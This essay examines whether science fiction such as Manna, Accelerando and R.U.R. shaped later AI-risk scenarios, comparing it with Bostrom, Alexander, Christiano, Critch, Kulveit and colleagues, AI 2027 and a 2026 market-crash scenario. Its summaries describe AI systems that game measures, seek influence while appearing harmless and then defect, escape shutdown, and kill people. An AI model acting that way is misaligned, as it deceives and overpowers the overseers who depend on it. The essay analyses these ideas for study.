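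Few of the students treated films as forecasts, but many expected milder versions of the problems in them. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction, so its images also reach people who don't seek them out. Vicsek and Pinter attribute the difference to a shortage of hopeful stories, which fits with utopias being hard to write. But the interviews can't show that films caused the difference, because disasters may be easier to describe even for people who have never seen one on screen.

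People who watch a lot of science fiction are more favourable to some of the technology in it. In a February 2024 survey, 1,015 American adults rated their support for developing mind uploading, the technology that Amber uses in *Accelerando*, on a scale from 0 to 4. Support rose by 0.27 points with each step up a four-point scale of how often people watched science fiction, after allowing for age, education and other differences. That puts daily viewers about 0.8 points above people who hardly ever watch. Uploading often ends horribly on screen, so frightening stories don't necessarily put people off. But people who already find the idea exciting may watch more science fiction.

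Appel, Krause and colleagues argue in *Meaning Through Fiction* that science fiction gives meaning to new technologies that people would otherwise find disconcerting. Fiction could therefore reassure some people and alarm others. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction* (2026), a review of English-language research up to 2025, concludes that fiction's effect on the public depends heavily on context.

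An experiment could separate the effect of a story from the tastes of its audience. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants give their views on AI, read a packet of texts and then answer again. One packet contains articles about severe, large-scale risks. If one group instead read the Terrafoam chapters of *Manna* and another read the same argument as a plain essay, comparing how their views changed would show how much the storytelling adds.

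## Did these stories shape later scenarios of AI risk?

Since 2004, philosophers, economists and AI researchers have written their own scenarios in which people lose their place in the economy. Many describe gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, without a revolt or a coup. Parts of these scenarios closely resemble *Manna* or *Accelerando*, but the writers may not have taken their ideas from novels.

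### What would count as influence?

The best evidence that a story shaped a later scenario is a mention of the story by the scenario's writer. Use of a term that the story made familiar is weaker evidence, and a similarity in ideas alone is weaker still.

A scenario named after a story may owe it little else. The informal online forecast *the autofac era* takes its title from Philip K. Dick's "Autofac", but its writer explains that the story only inspired the name and that its details don't matter. The forecast assumes that somebody has to keep the consumer economy going, whereas Dick's survivors are trying to stop the deliveries.

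Shared words are also unreliable evidence of influence. A writer could use the word "robot" in any of these scenarios without having read Čapek. The blogger Scott Alexander and Charles Stross both write about "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, but computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology coined the word before either of them used it.

A story and a later scenario may share an idea only because two people thought about the same problem. In *R.U.R.* and *Manna*, competition forces firms to buy machines, and an economist could work that out without reading either. A missing citation doesn't rule out influence, because a philosopher may not think to cite a novel they loved as a teenager.

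Influence can also run from research to fiction, as when Vonnegut's hero credits his ideas to Norbert Wiener.

### Bostrom's wealthy society with nobody in it

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines people who have uploaded their minds and compete for work. One of them wonders why she should know arithmetic when she can buy time from a company that does it better. She then outsources her use of language, and finally her personal decisions, which she hands to a module that scans her goals and manages her assets. Uploads who keep these abilities lose out to those who don't, because doing the work themselves is less efficient. In the end there may be only unconscious modules trading with each other, in a society that could be enormously rich but would have nobody to enjoy its wealth.

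The story closest to Bostrom's scenario is *Accelerando*, in which people who join Economics 2.0 replace their consciousness with a log of bids. But Stross is mostly interested in the people who refuse to join and have to flee, while Bostrom worries more about what the winners become. Bostrom adds that people who keep their hobbies might survive without falling in number, even as their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards nothing. He would still call this a disaster, because others would use up resources that could have supported more worthwhile lives.

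The dates make it unlikely that Bostrom took the idea from Stross. Bostrom circulated a draft in May 2001, and "Lobsters", the first of the stories that became *Accelerando*, appeared in the June 2001 issue of *Asimov's Science Fiction*. The stories about Economics 2.0 came out later.

Shared sources explain the likeness better. Bostrom cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote about uploading in the 1980s, and a 1994 article by Robin Hanson on the economics of uploads. Hanson's article appeared in *Extropy*, the magazine of the extropians, a movement that hoped to overcome ageing and other human limits through technology. Stross also drew on Moravec and the extropians, and on Vernor Vinge.

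### Alexander's ascended economy

Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother wants to drive her child to football practice. The company replaces all its people with software and robots because each replacement is profitable. An automated fund buys its shares. Eventually the batteries power trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies, and no person wants anything from the arrangement.

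In his simplest version, one company turns steel into mining robots, and another uses mining robots to produce steel. The two could trade with each other forever, like the builders and power plants in the example of von Neumann's model.

Alexander then argues against himself. The first companies had to sell to people, later ones had to sell to those companies, and people ultimately own them all. Nobody has a reason to pay for a loop that serves no one, so it would have to form by accident. This could happen in a long chain of firms if each slightly misjudged what the next one wanted. If each of a hundred firms passed on 99 per cent of its customer's purpose, only about 37 per cent of the original purpose would remain at the end, even though every customer would be nearly satisfied.

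The closest match in fiction is again *Accelerando*, which also has companies that run themselves. Stross's alien corporations steal minds and use them as currency. Alexander thought the companies he imagined might make everybody rich at first, especially if governments handed out shares, but would be very hard to regulate. He didn't expect this future, because he thought superintelligent AI would probably emerge in a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it.

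### Christiano and the trouble with measurement

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano offered a different mechanism in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning works best on goals that are easy to measure, so society will get better at those and neglect the rest. For example, it is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, so a police force that uses software to lower that number may hide its failures and suppress complaints. People could fix each bad measure as they noticed it, until the system eventually became too complex. They might keep getting richer, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

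Pohl's *The Midas Plague* uses the same mechanism for comedy. The Ration Board wants people to consume goods but can only inspect the goods for wear, so Morey sends a robot out in his golf shoes. Morey does well out of gaming the measure, whereas in Christiano's scenario the machines game it and people may be unable to tell.

Christiano adds a more violent second stage. Training may produce AI systems that seek influence, because scoring well on whatever the trainers measure is a way to gain it. These systems would be useful and look harmless until a war or a cyberattack gave them a chance to stop cooperating. This resembles the last part of Forster's "The Machine Stops", where one failure leads to another and nobody can do without the Machine, although Forster's Machine merely breaks down.

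### Critch's production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) begins almost exactly as *Manna* does. Technology companies sell a "management assistant" that becomes good enough to manage staff directly, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies find it fastest to deal with each other, and those in mining, construction, utilities and precision manufacturing can soon supply everything the group needs. The companies in the group replace their remaining workers, who get generous retirement packages. Goods are so cheap that nobody can show a court any harm, and board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time people are sure, they can't shut the companies down. Industry then kills everyone by using up or destroying farmland, drinking water and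 oxygen.

In *Manna*, the owners keep control of the software and put everyone else in cubes. In the production web, the owners die too.

Critch tells the story several times. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate instead of falling behind. The ending stays the same because competition always rewards whoever removes people from the process. He varies the details to show which ones don't matter, and he urges readers to look for causes outside the usual "cast" of agents in stories about the future. The retellings are a good answer to the habit of inventing one machine and one culprit, but they are weaker evidence that the ending is likely, since Critch chose it for every version.

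The fastest version ends with automated organisations covering the Earth in factories, each of which builds five more a day until its resources run out. If none ran out, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days, or one for every two and a half square kilometres of land. Critch remarks that this ending strongly resembles Dick's "Autofac", but he doesn't say the story was his source.

### Kulveit, Drago and Laine: when nobody needs people

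*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) turns these mechanisms into a general argument that economies and states have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function. Workers receive about 60 per cent of American output as pay, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI can do all this work, people lose much of their influence even if they can still vote.

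*R.U.R.* contains part of this argument, since a government with an army of Robots no longer needs its citizens to fight. But the Robots in Čapek's play revolt, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario that requires only people and institutions following ordinary incentives. They also discuss culture, which the stories cover much less. In their account, AI could write the songs and news, choose who sees them, and eventually become much of the audience.

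The argument applies to *Player Piano*, in which the government taxes the machines and uses the money to house and feed people. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this kind of solution only moves the problem from the economy to the state. A state that lives on taxes from AI no longer depends on its citizens' work, while they depend on it for everything, so it might stop supporting them. Vonnegut never asks why the government in his novel keeps paying.

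*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine published in April 2025, centres on economies that no longer need people. The idea comes from the resource curse, economists' term for the way governments that live on oil revenue often neglect their people because they can get rich without an educated and productive population. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on whole economies. Firms would first stop hiring junior staff, then automate upwards through the ranks.

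This is close to the American half of *Manna*, where the rich keep the unemployed alive as cheaply as possible. Brain's hero has to move to Australia to escape this, but Drago and Laine want to prevent the problem at home by strengthening democracy and spreading AI widely, so that it makes people more useful. Norway is a reason to take their remedy seriously, because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

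*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues and a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh both assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power. The novels usually make the same assumption, as in *Manna*, where no recession or election delays version 4.0.

### Whom do the scenarios cite?

| Scenario | Fiction it names | Earlier thinkers it credits |
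|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | *Brave New World*, on another point | Moravec, Hanson |
| *Ascended Economy?* | None | Nick Land, Hanson |
| *What failure looks like* | None | No one for the main idea, which Christiano says isn't new |
| Critch | "Autofac", as a resemblance | Alexander and several researchers |
| Kulveit and colleagues | None | Bostrom, Alexander, Christiano, Critch, Hanson |

These writers mostly cite each other. Kulveit and colleagues, for example, credit Alexander with the idea that some AI systems might own themselves. Companies that own themselves were already common in Stross's *Accelerando*, but nobody in the table mentions the novel. Stross's talk comparing corporations to slow AI came a year after Alexander's post.

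Fiction may have influenced Alexander indirectly through Nick Land, the British philosopher he credits with inspiring his post. In the 1990s Land described capitalism as a kind of machine intelligence, drawing on cyberpunk such as William Gibson's *Neuromancer* and on films such as *Blade Runner*. Any influence by this route came from works like these rather than from the stories about automated production and trade.

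The clearest literary borrowing in the group is from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men" (1925), which is not about machines. Bostrom contrasts a world that ends with a bang with one that ends with a whimper, and Christiano uses the same pair for the two parts of his scenario. The phrase is now so common that both writers may have used it without thinking of the poem.

### What researchers and executives read

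For *What AI Researchers Read* (2023), Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed 20 AI researchers in Britain about their reading and how it affected their careers, their research and the way they talked about AI. Interviews can reveal the influence of books people read for pleasure, which citations don't show. But 20 people are too few to show how common such influence is, and someone who became a computer scientist may remember a favourite robot novel as more decisive than it was.

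There is more public evidence about the people who run AI companies, and much of it concerns the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks. In his Culture series, superintelligent machines called Minds run a society without money or compulsory work. People there have lost nearly every economic role except customer, and most are very happy.

*The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) collects technology executives' endorsements of Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. Elon Musk has called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks describes, and his family office is named Excession after one of the novels. Jeff Bezos calls Banks a huge personal favourite, and Mark Zuckerberg chose *The Player of Games* for his public book list. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called the series the best picture of a future after human-level AI. Dario Amodei of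 Anthropic wrote in 2024 that "The Culture's values are a winning strategy".

This is the strongest kind of evidence, because these men name the books and some explain what they like about them. The evidence for Sam Altman of OpenAI is weaker. Boucher and McAvan list him among those who have said they like Banks, but their evidence is that commentators have compared his plans to the Culture.

It is harder to show that the novels changed what anybody did. A company that already wants to build superintelligent AI has an obvious use for a story in which this turns out well. Boucher and McAvan similarly think the novels provide ready-made images for justifying plans, and they warn against treating science fiction as the cause of those plans.

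Stross is less cautious in a 2023 essay, where he complained that Silicon Valley billionaires grew up on science fiction and are now trying to make it real. He repeated a well-known joke in which a novelist invents the Torment Nexus as a warning and a technology company proudly announces that it has built one. The complaint fits Banks rather badly, because many readers would like to live in the Culture. Banks was a socialist who disliked the super-rich, so it would be fairer to say that his admirers have taken up his ideas about machines without his politics.

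The executives' reading lists that Boucher and McAvan gather also include Heinlein, Asimov, Stephenson and Tolkien, but not *Player Piano*, *Manna* or *Accelerando*. The people building AI seem to have got their idea of a machine economy mainly from a novelist who left out prices and wages.

### Scenarios that are stories

Some of the scenarios are themselves fiction. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four others, follows an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research. Scott Alexander, one of the five, rewrote the team's material to make it more engaging. In the worse of the story's two endings, AI systems build a robot economy in special economic zones, and in 2030, when they want the remaining land, they kill nearly everyone with biological weapons.

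The massacre in *AI 2027* recalls *R.U.R.*, but the AI systems wait until their factories can run without people. Čapek's Robots kill the people who could have made more Robots, and then begin to die out. The AI systems' motive is closer to that of the Vile Offspring in *Accelerando*, who take Earth apart for its material.

Kokotajlo's team supported the story with separate forecasts of computing power and research speed, which a novelist wouldn't normally do. A reader who disagrees with one forecast can see what would change. But the story still has to include specific dates, names and weapons, and readers can mistake these details for evidence, as they can with a novel. Christiano acknowledges in his own scenario that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be very unlikely.

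Laine went further and wrote a short story, published in 2023, in which explorers send drones over an alien planet and find grey ocean, warehouses full of crates and automated assembly lines. Posting as l rudolf l, he explains that he wanted to combine Christiano's whimper with Bostrom's image of a Disneyland without children, which he considers one of the most poetic disasters imaginable. His explanation is good evidence that earlier scenarios shaped the story. Writing it may well have sharpened his interest in the problem too, and in 2025 he helped write *The Intelligence Curse*.

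He also remarks that the community around the online forum LessWrong, where many of these scenarios first appeared, has an enormous amount of fiction in its canon. His examples include a Harry Potter novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Alexander's novel *Unsong*. The scenarios themselves can be close to fiction. Alexander opens *Growing Children For Bostrom’s Disneyland* (2014) by admitting that the second half should have been a science fiction story, but he was too lazy to change it.

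*The Future of Humanity*, an earlier paper by Bostrom, is much less favorable to fiction. He observes that people have often projected their hopes and fears onto the future, or used it as a setting for entertainment and satire, and that they rarely treat it as something they should try to describe accurately.

### Citrini's crash of 2028

The scenario with the most immediate effect came from finance. On 22 February 2026, the investment newsletter Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written with the investor Alap Shah. It is a fictional report from June 2028, when American unemployment has passed 10 per cent and share prices are 38 per cent below their peak. It opens with a note that it is a scenario, not a prediction or "AI doomer fan-fiction".

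In Citrini's scenario, AI works as well as its supporters hope. Companies dismiss office workers and spend part of the savings on more AI, which lets them dismiss more. The former office workers stop spending and fall behind on their mortgages. Output still looks healthy in the official figures, but the money never reaches households. Citrini calls this "ghost GDP" and remarks that machines spend nothing on luxuries. Walter Reuther's question to the Ford official raised the same problem about the automated engine line. None of the novels matches the scenario closely, because in both Vonnegut and Pohl the government makes sure people get the goods.

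American shares fell the next day, with the Dow Jones index losing more than 800 points, or about 1.7 per cent. Many newspapers blamed the post, but investors were also worried about new tariffs. IBM's shares fell by 13 per cent after Anthropic announced that its AI could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that many of IBM's customers still use. The post probably made investors more nervous, but it is impossible to say how much of the fall it caused.

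Many economists were unimpressed. Noah Smith called the post a scary bedtime story and complained that it had no clear economic model. Frank Flight, replying for Citadel Securities, listed the unlikely conditions that a lasting collapse would require.

The idea of ghost GDP is the weakest part. As in the example of the town whose machines take over all the work, the pay that office workers lose becomes somebody else's income. Businesses sell as much as before if the recipients spend or invest that income, but they sell less and soon cut production if the recipients leave much of it idle.

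In that case GDP would fall too, and the crisis would show up in the official figures as an ordinary recession. Citrini's spiral of layoffs could still happen, at least for a few years.
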